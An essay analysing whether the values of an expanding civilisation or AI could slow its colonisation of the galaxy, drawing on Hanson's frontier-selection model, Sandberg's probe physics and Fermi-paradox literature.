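The argument's weakness is that a front can advance steadily without exponential growth. Once probes occupy the space behind the front, the number of settled systems grows with the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate is three divided by the age of the expansion in years. After a million years, that rate is 0.0003 per cent. Each new system also supplies its own raw material, so the expansion need not exhaust the resources it depends on. Haqq-Misra and Baum acknowledged that the limits to growth might lie beyond the planetary scale, that a slow-growing civilisation could still colonise space, and that it could explore with small, long-lived probes. Their argument gives more reason to doubt that a civilisation would survive long enough to launch probes than to think that its probes would spread slowly.

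Starling and Forgan (2013), in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, tested how the treatment of a home planet affects a civilisation's success. They simulated a galaxy of billions of stars 30 times, letting life arise, evolve and sometimes die out. They gave each civilisation a fixed score α between −1 and +1. A mutualist, with a negative score, helps its planet's ecology, while a parasite, with a positive one, exploits it. Parasites had a higher chance of destroying themselves early:

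P = min[1/(ν(1 − α)), 1]

where ν measures how readily the planet recovers. In compensation, parasites could spread to other planets more easily. Starling and Forgan then let parasites, and only parasites, travel to other stars at a speed of α times a chosen maximum. On arrival they could take over a living planet if intelligence had not yet evolved there.

| Maximum speed | Result |
|---|---|
| No travel between stars | Mutualists do better, with about five extreme mutualists for every extreme parasite |
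| 0.00001c | The parasites' peak number roughly doubles |
| 0.0001c | Parasites become the most numerous |
| 0.001c | Parasites dominate, and the mutualists' peak falls to about a third |

Starling and Forgan built the link between restraint and slower expansion into the simulation's rules, so these results are not evidence for it. They also left out self-replicating probes, the settlement of lifeless worlds, and colonies that found further colonies. The simulation does test whether careful use of a home planet is an advantage, and the answer depends on travel speed. Parasites overtake mutualists at about the speeds human spacecraft have already reached. At 0.01c, the speed in the original LessWrong post, parasites would presumably win easily.

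Starling and Forgan nonetheless concluded that mutualists probably prevail, because they doubted that colony ships could go fast enough. A rocket with the exhaust speed of a Saturn V could reach 0.0001c only if all but 0.004 per cent of its mass were fuel. They also calculated that bringing one ton to 0.1c takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. They put this at about ten times the world's energy consumption without giving a period, but the world at the time used that much in roughly eight hours. That is a lot of energy for one ton, but it would hardly be an obstacle for a civilisation that can build machines from asteroids.

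### Never launching a probe

Newman and Sagan thought that immortality might lead a society to refuse to launch interstellar missions. If its members had abolished ageing and disease, almost all deaths would be accidental, and interstellar flight would be among the most dangerous activities. Cautious people would outlive bold ones until the whole society was committed to staying as it was. The argument applies poorly to a machine, which could send a copy and stay safely at home.

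The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in *Scientific American* in 2024 that intelligent machines "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", which might explain why we see no such machines. Natural selection has favoured creatures that survive and spread, but Rees and Livio expected it to play no part in the evolution of machines.

Craig Walton, an Earth scientist, replied in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and some non-random difference in which variants survive. Machines copying themselves across a galaxy would meet all three conditions. They would make copying errors and adapt to different local materials, and signals travelling at the speed of light would be too slow to keep distant copies the same. An AI determined to escape evolution would therefore have to stay at home. Walton also thought it implausible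 that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would have no interest in expanding.

His argument about selection applies only after an expansion has begun. Selection could make a spreading population of machines more expansive, but it has nothing to act on if there is only one mind and it never launches a copy. His point about aggression doesn't rule out an AI that serves peaceful makers who prefer to stay where they are. Rees and Livio's suggestion shows at most that a machine could lack an inherited urge to expand. Such a machine could still act on Bostrom's reasons for expecting expansion, which depend on what resources are useful for.

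A commenter on Walton's post questioned whether evolution favours star travel, because evolved creatures repeat behaviour that was useful to their ancestors, and star travel never was. Walton accepted that space had offered no such advantage so far, but pointed out that intelligence has made colonising it possible. Another commenter added that space is so hostile that the smallest mistake would kill a traveller. Walton replied that this is a much bigger problem for organisms than for machines, some of which are already leaving the solar system.

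A refusal to colonise would also have to be complete to prevent expansion altogether. An article in Nautilus uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that all members of every alien species would avoid colonising forever.

### Deliberating before the first launch

An intelligence that cares about its effect on others has a good reason to think before launching probes, because it may be unable to call them back. Suppose it changes its mind ten years after a launch and sends new orders at the speed of light. If the probe travels at 0.1c without stopping, the orders reach it about 11 years after launch. At 0.99c the wait grows to 1,000 years, and at 0.999999c to ten million years. Its values might therefore lead it to delay the launch or to choose slower probes, which new orders would reach sooner. Probes that stop to make copies are also easier to reach, since the orders gain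 on them during every pause.

If the intelligence deliberated at home for a million years before expanding, it would reach every star a million years later, but it would spread at the same speed. That delay is about a ten-thousandth of the galaxy's age, although a rival could use the time to get ahead.

A self-maximiser might also wait before leaving. In two of the cases Hanson analysed, colonists whose preferences came purely from competition would do best to launch only after growth at home had slowed. An expander that waits while its resources are multiplying quickly can send more or better probes. We should therefore attribute to values only the time a scrupulous expander takes beyond what a self-maximiser would.

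### Leaving inhabited or wild systems alone

Newman and Sagan imagined a "Codex Galactica", a strict law against colonising or contacting populated planets. The related zoo hypothesis holds that extraterrestrial civilisations have deliberately left Earth undisturbed. Such a rule would delay the arrival of machines in the protected systems, possibly forever, but the expansion could continue around those systems.

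Participants in the original LessWrong exchange observed that most systems are probably lifeless, so detours would be rare. Even if a very broad rule left only one system in a thousand open to the expander, the permitted systems would be about ten times as far apart as stars in general, because average spacing varies with the inverse cube root of density. Its probes would have to travel farther between stops, but they would make fewer stops.

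Finding out which systems are inhabited could take longer than avoiding them. Haqq-Misra and Baum noted that oxygen, ozone and methane in a planet's atmosphere can suggest life from a great distance but cannot prove it. An expander content with strong evidence could survey the next systems by telescope while its probes built copies of themselves. One that had to rule out microbes under the ice of every moon would need to land and drill, and its probes would wait at each system until that was done. The delay depends more on how certain the expander wants to be that a system is lifeless than on how many worlds it spares.

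To enforce a law barring everyone from settling inhabited planets, its makers would need ships or machines wherever someone might break it. Newman and Sagan accordingly imagined the law as the work of a civilisation that dominated the galaxy. Wanting to protect life from everyone therefore gives an expander a reason to arrive early, which it would not have if it only wanted to keep its own probes away from life.

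### Checking each copy

Sagan and Newman's 1983 paper also argued against building self-replicating probes at all. According to Centauri Dreams, they thought that such machines would behave too much like viruses, endangering their creators and every species they met, and that civilisations would see the danger and build none. One reader objected that people had built 55,000 nuclear weapons despite recognising their danger.

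A less drastic precaution would be to inspect each new probe before it could make others. This would lengthen the pause at every system, but checking the probe's stored instructions might be quick. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent checks each miss one faulty copy in 10,000. Together they would miss one in a trillion, so even if all of a hundred billion copies were faulty, the expected number to pass would be 0.1. This result holds only if the checks are independent, since a flaw common to all three could let the same fault through each time.

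Readers of Centauri Dreams disagreed about whether this would be enough. One argued that designers could eliminate mutation because machines can store and transmit information almost without error. Another answered that prevention had to be completely certain, because nobody could reverse the mistake once a badly behaved lineage was spreading among the stars. Even without copying errors, probes with identical instructions could come to behave differently if they learned from what they encountered, as they might have to. An inspector would then have to judge what each probe was likely to do. If an expander insisted that its makers judge every case, each decision would have to wait for a signal to travel home and back, which would take longer the further it had spread.

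A biologist among the readers suggested borrowing limits from living things. Most human cells can divide only about 40 times. If designers gave probes the same limit, 40 doublings would produce about a trillion probes, more than enough for every star in the galaxy. But the limit would also cap the number of successive hops at 40. With hops of 10 light-years, the fortieth and last generation would be at most 400 light-years from home, while crossing the galaxy would take 10,000 generations. The front would advance at the same speed as without the limit until the expansion suddenly ended.

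### Remaining one coordinated agent

Rulers who did not care about wild planets might still forbid interstellar colonies. Robin Hanson has argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a central government may ban them because it could not control them. The astronomer Frank Drake had earlier listed a similar fear, that colonies beyond a government's reach might one day attack it, among the possible reasons we have not met aliens.

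Distant colonies are hard to control because signals cannot travel faster than light. A reader of Hanson's post considered a colony only 25 light-years away. The government could install a governor and a garrison, but a question and its answer would take 50 years, and reinforcements would take generations to arrive. The reader saw little reason for the garrison to keep obeying. If an intelligence insists on being able to consult every part of itself within a century, it cannot spread more than 50 light-years from its centre, however good its probes are.

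States have sometimes restrained themselves for comparable reasons. Another reader said that imperial Rome stopped expanding because conquests produced popular generals who threatened the emperor. Ming China sent enormous fleets as far as East Africa and then gave up the voyages. A powerful state can choose to stop, but its choice does not stop others. Portuguese ships entered the Indian Ocean about 65 years after the last Ming voyage.

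A permanent ban would also have to be almost perfect. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that thousands of people a year escaped even from North Korea. Suppose a government has a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of failing to stop a launch. The ban then has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years, and a probe gets away after 100,000 years on average. Even a ban this strict would delay expansion only modestly on a galactic timescale. A superintelligent government might do much better, particularly if it controlled every machine capable of building a probe, but it would have to stay competent and committed for as long as the ban was to last.

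An intelligence need not be benevolent to want to stay in control. A self-maximiser that wants to command its territory has the same problem with distant colonies as a human government. One that wants only to multiply its copies might not care whether they obey, provided they remain enough like it. The need for coordination would therefore slow intelligences that value unity, including some self-maximisers, more than those that don't.

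An expansion might also slow because it had lost its unity. In *Computer simulation of cultural drift*, the sociologist William Bainbridge let colonies' cultures change at random in matters of little practical importance. The colonies expanded more slowly than models without such drift predict, spread irregularly, and left habitable worlds near home unsettled, without anyone in the simulation having to decide on restraint. If the result applied to probes, an expander that kept its copies faithful to their original purpose might outpace one that let them change, even though careful checking takes time.

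### Goals that one system can satisfy

An intelligence might have no use for a second star. If it wanted to look after one planet or finish a fixed piece of work, its home system might have enough resources for billions of years. Starling and Forgan wondered whether a mutualist civilisation would want to travel to other stars except to escape the death of its own. If such a civilisation arose as late in the life of a Sun-like star as ours did, it would have about five billion years before it had to leave.

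The usual objection, from Bostrom, is that even an agent with purely local goals would be safer and better informed if it controlled more. But safety might not require much territory. The agent could place defences in the nearest systems, and each further layer would probably add less protection than the one before. How far it expanded would depend on the threats it expected. Natural hazards would give it little reason to go beyond its neighbourhood, but an expanding rival could grow stronger with every system it took and might eventually overcome a fixed ring of defences.

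Such an agent could also spread quickly while using few resources. It might send one small probe to every system in the galaxy, with instructions to make a few copies, watch for rivals and leave everything else untouched. The probes could travel as fast as a self-maximiser's and might spend less time at each stop, since they would have less to build. Modest goals therefore limit what an expander does with a star more reliably than how soon it arrives.

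This also affects the suggestion in the original LessWrong exchange that evolved values favour restraint more often than arbitrary ones. Suppose that five per cent of AIs with evolved values would stay at home, compared with one per cent of AIs with random goals. Restraint would be five times as common in the first group, but 95 per cent of that group would still expand, compared with 99 per cent of the second. On these invented numbers, learning that an AI had evolved values would barely change our estimate of how likely it was to expand. Some of the AIs that stayed at home might still send watchers.

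## The case that competition sets the speed

A rule against fast growth slows an expansion only while every colony at its edge obeys it. If one colony ignores the rule and launches its probes sooner, its descendants reach the next unclaimed stars first and keep moving ahead. The obedient colonies survive, but they fall behind the front and no longer affect how fast it moves. On this view, the founders' values affect the front's speed only near the start. Farther out, selection at the frontier for faster colonies would produce much the same speed whatever those values were.

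### Hanson's leading edge

Hanson worked this out formally in 1998. He made four assumptions about the colonists:

- Their values differ, or change enough to produce differences.
- Each colony decides for itself when and how to launch.
- Nobody enforces claims to empty star systems, so whoever arrives first owns them.
- The expansion has gone on for long enough that faster colonists have replaced slower ones at the edge.

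He also assumed that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has the same technology.

Suppose that a colony launches N probes. Some will hit dust or break down on the way. Let A be the number that must set out for one to arrive on average. Hanson's growth factor is

G = N/A

or the average number of a colony's probes that survive the trip. A colony that launches 1,000 probes, of which one in 250 survives, has a G of 4. Written out in full,

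G = R(s) / [C(v, h) × A(x, v, h)]

where R is the colony's resources after a pause of s, less the fixed cost of launching equipment, and C is the cost of one more probe with cruise speed v and hardness h (its resistance to damage). A longer pause gives the colony more to spend. A longer flight x destroys more probes.

Let T be the time from one landing to the next, so that the front speed is x/T. Colonists at the leading edge must choose the distance, timing, speed and hardness that

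maximise x/T subject to G ≥ 1.

A lineage with G below 1 dies out, however fast it travels, but one with G above 1 has probes to spare. It could launch a little earlier with fewer probes, or send them a little farther and lose more of them, and still replace itself. If colonists vary enough, some lineage will do this and pull ahead, and its descendants will form the new edge. This repeats until the lineage at the edge has no surplus left to trade for speed. At that point G equals 1, so on average only one of each colony's probes survives to found another colony.

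Hanson returned to the subject in 2008 in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a book chapter about humanity's descendants in a million years. He compared colonists at the edge to plants that scatter thousands of seeds, of which on average one survives to scatter its own. The galaxy still fills because colonists who fall behind the edge send more probes over shorter distances, and their numbers grow.

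Competition rewards tough probes as well as fast ones. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of arrival to one in a million. Hanson therefore reckons that colonists would value a million probes with half the risk as highly as a trillion ordinary ones. An expander that took great care to make its probes reliable might lose little speed, or even gain some.

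### Why the fastest colonists still pause

If the risk per light-year is constant, the condition on G implies Hanson's result that even pure competitors should wait for growth at home to slow.

With constant risk, the distance a colony can aim for grows with the logarithm of the number of probes it launches. If L is the distance over which the number of surviving probes falls by a factor of e (about 2.7), then setting G to 1 gives x = L ln N. Dividing the time for one generation by this distance gives

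1/w = 1/v + s/(L ln N)

where w is the front speed. For a given cruise speed and level of risk, the best pause is the one that makes (ln N)/s as large as possible. This is the colony's average growth rate since landing. As long as the colony is growing faster than its average so far, waiting raises the average. It should launch when its growth has slowed to that average.

Suppose, for illustration, that probes travel at 0.1c and half of those still flying are lost every 7 light-years. A new colony needs 50 years to gather the resources for one probe. The number of probes it has resources for then doubles every ten years for a century, and every 50 years after that.

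| Pause | Probes launched | Distance at which one survives on average | Front speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 2 | 7 light-years | 0.054c |
| 100 years | 32 | 35 light-years | 0.078c |
| 150 years | 1,024 | 70 light-years | 0.082c |
| 200 years | 2,048 | 77 light-years | 0.079c |
| 250 years | 4,096 | 84 light-years | 0.077c |

The colony that waits 150 years spreads faster than the one that waits 60, because the second launches only two probes, which cannot go far before both are likely to be lost. A 150-year pause in this example is therefore not evidence of scruples. If a careful expander spent another 50 years inspecting its probes without building more, its front would move about 6 per cent more slowly. If it left half its resources untouched, it would launch 512 probes at targets 63 light-years away, and its front would slow by only 2 per cent.

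Improving technology gives speed-seekers another reason to wait. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the condition for a later, faster probe to overtake an earlier one. If the probes travel a distance D at speeds v₁ and v₂, a delay of d years is worthwhile when

D(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

A probe travelling at 0.1c takes 1,000 years to cover 100 light-years, and one travelling at 0.11c takes 909. A civilisation that expected to be able to build the faster probe within 91 years would do better to wait for it.

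### What the front leaves behind

Hanson compared the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists at the edge want resources that support rapid growth. They have no reason to spend thousands of years taking a star apart if they can launch their probes without doing so. If those left behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they try to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation.

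This gives an unusual answer to the Fermi question, that a front could have passed through our part of the galaxy and left few visible works. Hanson cited a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that matter around each one intercepts less than one per cent of its light. His model is consistent with that result and allows for an occasional untouched system. Ours would have to be one of them by luck, since it still has asteroids from which a probe could make copies. The model also predicts signs that astronomers could look for, including a distant wall of activity at the present frontier, a local shortage of whatever supports the fastest growth, and debris from mines and failed probes.

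A slower expander could follow the first and use what it left behind. Hanson noted that this second wave might have very different preferences. If both waves started from the same place at about the same time and the second moved at 79 per cent of the first's speed, it would have reached about half the volume the first had. Colonists slowed by their values might therefore occupy many of the systems behind the front without having affected its speed.

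They could also descend from the colonists at the edge. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson considered colonies that leave a few members behind after launching their probes. The lineage loses very little if those members give up the race once the front is far away. Competition therefore selects only weakly against this behavior, and it does not determine what the people who stay will do. Hanson thought they could defend an established system against later arrivals with few resources. If so, their preferences, whatever they were, would determine what the region became for a long time.

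### Whether the colonists would vary

Hanson estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that his 2008 assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He said an evolutionary analysis of this sort requires that colonists pass on stable dispositions, that those dispositions vary enough, and that there are enough generations.

Shulman doubted that probes would vary much. Computers can compare redundant copies of their instructions and use error-correcting codes, so he expected meaningful mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. Assadi adds in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that people might be able to restore an AI to an earlier state if its goals had drifted.

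Redundancy can greatly reduce copying errors. Suppose that a probe's instructions fill an exabyte, or about eight billion billion bits, and that copying gets one bit in a trillion wrong. A single copy would contain about eight million errors. If a probe instead makes three copies and takes the majority value of each bit, an error gets through only where at least two copies are wrong in the same place. About one probe in 40,000 would then have an error, or about 2.4 million among a hundred billion probes. With five copies, the expected number of probes in the galaxy with an error falls to 0.000008.

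As with the inspections of new probes, a shared fault could undo this protection, and Craig Walton assumes in his argument about evolving machines that copying errors would occur. Most errors would presumably make a probe worse at its job or stop it working. An error would affect the front speed only if it made the lineage faster without damaging its ability to copy itself. But a lineage that lost its error correction could produce many variants, and only one would need to meet both conditions.

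Error correction also doesn't prevent differences in judgement. Suppose every probe has a perfect copy of the instruction to settle only lifeless systems. One colony might demand near-certainty that a system has no life, while another accepts a quick survey and launches 50 years sooner. If their descendants inherit these standards, the laxer one will spread along the front without any copying errors. The founders could specify the standard exactly, but the probes would then be less able to adapt to unforeseen conditions.

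Hanson pointed out that competition could also begin with colonists who set out to win. They would calculate the fastest strategy instead of waiting for mutation to find it. Given enough generations, one or two such colonists might suffice. Perfect copying would preserve their ambition as well as other colonists' restraint, so an expansion is uniform only if everyone who launches probes from home shares the same values.

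*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay that generalises Hanson's argument, separates selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. According to the essay, when values have not been fixed, selection within a civilisation is much stronger than selection between civilisations, because there is more room for competition inside a civilisation than between them. If a civilisation fixes its values before it expands, only selection between civilisations remains.

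Commenters doubted that either effect was strong. One said that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem more grasping than average, but not drastically so. The essay's author replied that the relevant race had not started, and imagined an expansion in which some colonists simply want territory and others insist on taking it safely. If the two groups competed separately, the first would probably win. If the cautious colonists joined the others to make their projects safer, they would slow those projects down, and the survivors would be those who did not insist on safety. Both outcomes depend on the assumption that safety measures noticeably slow expansion.

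### Whether selection would have time

The number of generations depends on how far each probe flies, but even hops of 70 light-years give about 1,400 in a crossing of the galaxy. Whether that is enough for selection to take effect depends heavily on how much faster the fast colonists are.

Consider a front that spreads in a circle through the galaxy's disc at speed w. At a distance r₀ from the origin, one colony founds a lineage that advances at a higher speed w′. Besides moving ahead, the lineage spreads sideways and cuts off its slower neighbours. If the stars are close enough together to treat the disc as continuous, its descendants make up the whole edge when the front reaches a distance of

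r = r₀ exp(π / √((w′/w)² − 1)).

If a lineage begins 100 light-years from the origin and spreads twice as fast as its neighbours, it takes over the whole edge of the expansion by the time the edge is about 600 light-years from the origin. With a 10 per cent speed advantage, it takes over at about 95,000 light-years, nearly the width of the galaxy. With a 2 per cent advantage, it would take over only at about 600 million light-years, but it would still hold about two-fifths of the edge at 50,000 light-years. Several fast lineages starting in different places would take over sooner than one.

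A scruple that halved the front speed would thus be very unstable if even one colony lacked it. One that slowed the front by 2 per cent could persist along much of the edge for the whole crossing, but it would barely change how long the galaxy took to fill. The trillionth that Shulman estimated for the Eudaimonians' instructions would be too small for selection to have almost any effect. Selection at the frontier is therefore strongest against the restraints that would most delay the galaxy's filling, provided that the colonists' values vary.

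The case for competition is weaker if probes are launched directly to their destinations, because this removes most of the generations. Sandberg contrasts Hanson's short hops, which give evolutionary pressures many opportunities to act, with the design in *Eternity in six hours*. In that design, probes go from one solar system to every reachable galaxy, and their copies then go to the stars inside each one. Two rounds of launches leave little time for fast lineages to replace slow ones, so competition would matter mainly before the launch, among those able to send the probes.

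Hanson assumed that nobody could make a probe that would reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage. The Milky Way is only about a tenth that wide, so this assumption doesn't rule out direct launches within the galaxy. His argument also depends on his explicit assumption that losses increase with distance, so that the fastest way to go very far is to stop often.

### Whether anyone could keep the colonists together

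Hanson did not think competition was inevitable. He imagined a strong central government that lasted a million years and gave all its colonists nearly the same personality, who each worked to prevent deviation in their neighbours, descendants and future selves. Such colonists would expand slowly if they wanted to. In his account, the temperaments that prevail depend on how well people coordinate during a crucial period that starts when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible.

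While the home system is still growing or innovating rapidly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who leaves without permission. This gets harder as growth and innovation slow. Once enough varied colonists are far enough away and moving fast enough, the home system can no longer reward or threaten them effectively. Hanson's result about pauses adds to the difficulty, because the same slowdown in growth gives colonists their best reason to leave.

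Even then, the centre might still catch the rebels, because they would lose time whenever they stopped to build. If they advanced at 0.082c with a 100-year start, a force travelling at 0.1c without stopping would catch them after about 470 years, if some of it survived the flight. But it would then have to defeat colonies that had had time to prepare. Hanson allowed that attackers might have enough resources for weapons that could destroy a colony from a distance, even if they did not have enough to invade.

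Bostrom had reached similar conclusions about competition in general. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes futures in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being that we care about. Agents that devote resources to things they value for their own sake may lose out to agents that put everything into growth. Bostrom argued that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits succeed could prevent this. A civilisation might, for example, tax growth and subsidise whatever it wanted to keep, so that valuing things other than growth was no longer a disadvantage.

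Farming may be a historical example of the process that Bostrom feared. Assadi notes that early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but that farming supported more people on the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win territorial conflicts, and most of the world became agricultural without anyone having chosen it. Assadi lists three things that could prevent competition from deciding humanity's future in the same way: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. If competition would decide the future in the absence of all three, then

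P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who gave even odds at each step should think there is at least one chance in eight that competition will decide.

A defensive advantage would help slower colonists survive, but it would do less to slow the frontier. Colonists with good defences might keep their own systems indefinitely, much as hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. But unclaimed systems have no defenders, so the race for them would continue, and only a government or some form of agreement could slow it.

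Regions that coordinate internally might still compete with each other. On a mailing list in March 1998, Hanson argued that each region would fear falling too far behind its neighbours, so the pressure for maximum speed would remain. Wei Dai asked whether this pressure would apply only at the borders, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted in his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said that someone would have to build a model to find out. Their exchange was about the space behind the front, and neither questioned that rivalry between regions could keep the front moving fast.

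Competition can also produce cooperation. Tomasik (2013) gives multicellular organisms and human societies as examples in *The Future of Darwinism*, and considers it unclear whether Darwinian competition or a unified government will determine the future. Multicellular organisms are a limited guide to what would happen across a galaxy, however, because their cells are close enough to exchange signals constantly.

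A single artificial mind that sent out copies of itself might need no government. If every copy had the same goal and judged that a slow expansion served it best, none would gain anything by racing ahead. They could follow a plan made before departure without consulting each other. Hanson expected some tension even within such a mind, because nearby parts can communicate much more easily than distant ones and so develop their own beliefs, goals and plans. Sandberg concludes that a civilisation has to settle its ground rules before its parts lose contact. If a mind did that, and no rival civilisation was expanding nearby, its own values would determine how fast it spread.

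### Selection, patience and costly values

Frontier selection acts on what colonists do, whatever their reasons. The Eudaimonians, who expand at full speed and use their territory only afterwards, would do as well at the front as colonists who wanted only territory. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* considers two reasons to think selection might be weak and accepts this as the better one, although its author was not fully persuaded by Shulman's version.

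According to Hanson's comment on Shulman's thought experiment, patient colonists would need both self-control and control of a large share of the competitors on the initial frontier to preserve a large share of the resources that the race had not burned. Frontier life might encourage some of the patience they needed, but it would give them less practice at stopping. In Hanson's 1998 model, colonists in a steadily moving wave are willing to wait any length of time for the return on an investment, as long as the return keeps up with the wave.

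Patience does not help a civilisation whose values forbid something that fast expansion requires, such as creating programs that suffer, which is Wei Dai's example. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* suggested that the strength of selection depends on how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. If the only route involved such programs, civilisations that refused to create them would fall behind those that did, whether out of indifference or to claim resources first. If there were several routes, a civilisation that rejected one could take another.

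## Which parts of an expansion values could slow

Values can slow an expansion by changing how fast the probes travel, how long they wait at each stop, how many stops they make or which systems they can use. The delay depends more on which of these a restraint affects than on how demanding the restraint sounds.

### Cruise speed

Sandberg considered a civilisation with a fixed stock of matter that can turn matter into energy without loss. It makes a share f of the stock into probes and uses the rest to launch them. Bringing a probe to Lorentz factor γ takes γ − 1 times the energy contained in the probe's own mass, so the stock runs out when

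(γ − 1)f = 1 − f

This means that γ = 1/f, and that the probes cruise at

v = c√(1 − f²)

A civilisation that turns 90 per cent of its stock into probes can launch them at 0.44c. If it turns half into probes, it can launch them at 0.87c, and if it turns a tenth, at 0.995c.

When Sandberg estimates the resources for very large launches, he uses a Lorentz factor of 3.7, which corresponds to an f of about 0.27. The table starts from that speed. The number and mass of the probes stay fixed, and the expander can hold back launch energy for other purposes.

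| Launch energy spent | Lorentz factor | Cruise speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years without stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.7 | 0.963c | 104,000 years |
| A half | 2.35 | 0.905c | 111,000 years |
| A tenth | 1.27 | 0.62c | 162,000 years |
| A hundredth | 1.027 | 0.23c | 439,000 years |
| A thousandth | 1.0027 | 0.073c | 1.4 million years |

In this range, an expander's speed depends on the resources it uses, so two expanders with the same engineering will travel equally fast only if they use the same amount. But an expander that holds back half the energy loses only 6 per cent of its speed, and one that holds back 99 per cent takes only about four times as long to cross the galaxy.

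An expander would rarely need to conserve resources so strictly within one galaxy. Sandberg calculates that the mass-energy of a single solar system could launch 5.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms at a Lorentz factor of 3.7 towards each of ten billion stars. A 500-ton replicator that braked with a perfect photon rocket would weigh about 3,600 tons at launch, less than a ten-trillionth of that mass. With a good fusion rocket it would weigh nearly nine billion tons, or about a six-millionth. Real launchers would waste energy, and most of the solar system's mass is in the Sun, which the expander might want to keep. Even so, it could leave nearly all of the solar system untouched and still launch replicators at high speed.

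Resources matter more at the beginning of an expansion. In one of Sandberg's examples, a civilisation that has only enough resources to travel at 0.55c needs 361 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. If it first settles nearby systems and pools their resources for one fast launch, it arrives after 214 years, including the time spent gathering them. A rule against harvesting those systems would delay this journey by 147 years.

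A self-replicating probe also has to stop. A launcher at home can accelerate it, but the probe has to carry the fuel to brake, and the amount it needs grows exponentially with its speed. *Eternity in six hours*, by Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, gives the launch mass of a probe that delivers a 30-gram replicator.

| Cruise speed | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
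| 0.5c | 79 grams | 20 kilograms | 31 tons |
| 0.8c | 208 grams | 13.6 tons | 32 million tons |
| 0.99c | 3.2 kilograms | 1.3 billion tons | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tons |

The last entry is heavier than Jupiter. Refusing a technology can therefore slow an expander in a way that using more matter cannot easily fix. If it considered antimatter too dangerous to store and fusion rockets proved impractical, it could not send a large fleet at 0.99c. It could still launch probes at 0.8c, but each would weigh 32 million tons. With 31-ton probes it would be limited to 0.5c, and a direct crossing of the galaxy would take 200,000 years instead of the 101,000 it would take at 0.99c.

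Stopping is harder for a rocket that provides its own speed. It doubles the change in velocity the rocket must deliver, which squares the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass (Bailer-Jones 2026, *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*). Daedalus, a fusion rocket that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, would have reached 0.123c with an exhaust speed of 0.033c, which takes a mass ratio of about 42. To stop using the same engine, the ship would need a ratio of about 1,700, or it could keep the ratio of 42 and travel at half the speed.

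A probe could save fuel by braking against the thin gas between the stars. Bailer-Jones describes a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field pushes against charged particles, but notes that it would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes. That would make it useless to a craft of a few grams, though it would suit a large nuclear rocket.

Dust sets another limit. Sandberg assumes that a probe cannot survive an impact with more energy than holds its own material together. If the probe has mass m, its material has a binding energy of k per kilogram and the grain has mass m(dust), the highest safe Lorentz factor is

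γ = 1 + km / (m(dust) c²)

For diamond, k is about 66 million joules per kilogram. Sandberg treats a grain of 2.5 micrograms as a plausible common hazard. A 30-gram probe could survive hitting one at up to 0.13c, a one-kilogram probe at up to 0.63c and a ten-kilogram probe at up to 0.97c. This limit also depends partly on resources, because an expander can go faster by building heavier probes. Nobody has tested such impacts even at 0.05c to 0.1c. Bailer-Jones cites simulations in which a centimetre of graphite or quartz protects a craft at those speeds from all but the largest grains.

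An expander can also send spare probes to make up for losses. *Eternity in six hours* assumes an expander sends 40 probes to each target galaxy at 0.99c, so that at least one should arrive, but only two at 0.8c or below. If the probes carried minds that mattered morally, a scrupulous expander might refuse to lose so many and choose the lower speed. Its direct journeys would then take about 24 per cent longer.

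Resources can do little about the heat. Interstellar gas hits a fast probe as a beam of high-energy protons. At a Lorentz factor of 2, or 0.87c, Sandberg puts the heating at 46,000 watts per square metre, about 34 times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth's distance. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of 12.2. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) likewise finds that the gas would hardly slow a large probe and that heating of the forward surface is the main constraint.

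Compact probes made of ordinary matter are limited to about 0.997c, a Lorentz factor of 12.2, because using more energy would only melt them. (A long, thin probe could go somewhat faster.) Two expanders that both reached this limit would travel equally fast whatever they wanted, so velocity independence holds there without qualification. An expander that stopped at 0.963c to save energy would need only 3.5 per cent more time.

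### The pause

Waiting at each stop slows the expansion far more. Even if probes travel at almost the speed of light, a century's pause every 10 light-years limits the expansion to about 0.09c.

Using less energy per launch delays the expansion's front in the same way as waiting longer at every star. At 0.963c, a 10-light-year hop takes 10.4 years. Halving the launch energy adds eight months to each hop, and cutting it to a hundredth adds 34 years. A rule that required a century of observation before each launch would delay the front about three times as much as cutting launch energy by 99 per cent.

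The effect of such a rule also depends on how long the probes would have stopped without it. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that an arriving replicator could put a system's resources to use in about 40 years. Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-replicating probe needed 500 years, largely because it collected fuel slowly. The next table applies the same restraints to both, assuming 10-light-year hops at 0.963c.

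| Time needed to build | Extra wait at each stop | Front speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | None | 0.2c | 500,000 years |
| 40 years | 100 years | 0.066c | 1.5 million years |
| 40 years | 10,000 years | 0.001c | 101 million years |
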